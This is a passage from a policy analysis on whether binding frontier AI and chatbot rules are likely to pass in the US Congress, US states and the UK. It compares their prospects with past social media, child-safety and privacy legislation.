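The similarity to social media gives reason to doubt that a federal AI law will pass soon. In both cases, large majorities of the public want regulation, company leaders say they welcome it, and legislators support it almost unanimously in votes that don't enact it. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 and deleted the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 to 0. Turkheimer thought the GUARD Act would pass if either chamber voted on it, and could fail only if someone "killed" it "in the dark", which is roughly what happened to the Kids Online Safety Act in the House. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

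A supporter of AI regulation can reply that the general social media bills failed for reasons that do not apply to frontier AI. House Republicans feared that a duty of care towards children would lead to censorship, and they have much less reason to fear that from a testing law. The House leaders who held back both kinds of bill will lose control of the agenda in January. Three states already have binding rules for frontier developers, and the leading companies already submit some models to government review, so a federal law would partly put existing practice into statute.

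This reply is convincing about social media content but less so about privacy. Most legislators want a privacy law, and a consent form or a right to delete data raises few censorship concerns. Yet Congress is still deadlocked, and ITIF (2025), a think tank sceptical of much technology regulation, lists preemption among the main reasons, along with disputes over private lawsuits and over whether people should have to opt in. Preemption has divided supporters of AI bills too, so the deadlock over privacy is a better warning for frontier AI than the Kids Online Safety Act. The December bills drop preemption, which may remove the dispute or just lose them Republican and industry support.

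The record on regulating social media could also improve. Mackiewicz wrote in September that a national law on platforms "has never looked more likely", with versions having passed the House and a Senate committee. If Congress passes one, it will have taken more than eight years from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Congress will still have until 2031 to regulate AI in the same amount of time.

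### Do chatbot rules help or displace frontier rules?

Child safety is the easiest place to start regulating AI. Cox told Semafor it was the one place with "pretty strong bipartisan agreement", and Chris Lehane of OpenAI said many people see AI in general through that lens. Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, advised colleagues to move the issue "away from speech and toward public health". His advice is a good example of subsystem shopping, since the parties fight about speech far more than about addiction.

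A chatbot law could help frontier rules by providing a regulator with staff, technical knowledge and the power to demand information. It would also show companies and legislators that binding duties on AI are workable. British ministers have used the Online Safety Act in much this way, starting with a broad law and then adding age limits and chatbots to the system it created.

The American experience is less encouraging. FOSTA-SESTA, the TikTok law and the Take It Down Act each dealt with one narrow problem, and no general platform law followed. The narrow laws may not have been the cause, since the wider bills had other opponents. But Kingdon noted that a policy window can close when legislators feel they have done enough, and child safety has already taken legislative time from frontier AI. Ted Cruz cited child safety as his reason for cancelling a markup before the August recess. OpenAI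 supports some age restrictions, which would burden it less than government control over the release of its models.

Regulating chatbots and social media together also draws AI rules into older disputes over internet regulation. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills that covered addictive design and AI chatbots together, setting up a clash with the House's package, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the House package as an attempt to control web browsing and private messages (McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*). Civil liberties groups have less reason to oppose a law on testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

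Many chatbot bills copy social media measures that may not work. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills and criticised their use of age checks, content restrictions and bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. If the copied measures fail or annoy adults, as age checks did in Britain, voters may become less willing to support other AI rules.

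On balance, chatbot rules are more likely to help frontier regulation if they come with duties on frontier developers or leave room for them. The most dangerous deal for frontier rules would protect children in exchange for overriding state laws on frontier developers, like the compromise Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted in 2025.

### The United States

In US states, binding rules on frontier AI have proved more achievable than general rules on social media. The states acted sooner after the technology's release, and they required disclosure, incident reports and audits, which are easier to defend in court than age limits or rules on posts. The main threat to these laws is preemption by Congress.

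A federal frontier law is also somewhat more achievable than a general platform law was, because its supporters' aims don't conflict and some of the companies it would bind are asking for it. Disclosure and incident reporting are the parts most likely to pass, since companies already do much of this under state law. A government power to block releases is much less likely to pass while President Trump can veto it, even though his administration already reviews some models informally. These judgements rest more on the nature of the proposals than on legislative results, because Congress has passed no more for frontier AI than it had for platforms at the same stage.

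Chatbot rules for children are not clearly easier to pass than the Kids Online Safety Act. They have similar supporters, raise the same objections about age checks and speech, and also need floor time in the House and Senate.

### The United Kingdom

In Britain, unlike in the US, binding regulation is for now less likely for frontier AI than it was for social media, even though Parliament could pass an AI law more easily than Congress could. Every government after 2019 wanted an online safety law, though they argued about its contents. The present government argues that Britain should not have a frontier AI law yet.

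Ministers have more to lose by regulating AI than they did by regulating social media. If a social network had left Britain over the Online Safety Act, its users would have complained and moved to another. Losing access to the best AI models would do more harm, but the risk may be smaller than ministers suggest, since WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave over encryption and stayed after a compromise. A similar compromise on AI could begin with the incident reports and published safety plans that California already requires.

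Frontier AI also lacks a campaign like the one bereaved parents led for online safety. Ian Russell could describe what had happened to his daughter, while most warnings about superintelligence concern possible future harm. However, families have already linked chatbots to deaths, and ministers already have the power to regulate chatbots without a new bill. Binding British rules on chatbots are therefore likely to come well before any on frontier models.

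The social media ban for under-16s shows how quickly this could change, because pressure from Parliament helped win over reluctant ministers within 18 months. Supporters of frontier AI rules could also try to amend a government bill, but they would need a suitable bill and support from far more MPs than have backed them so far.
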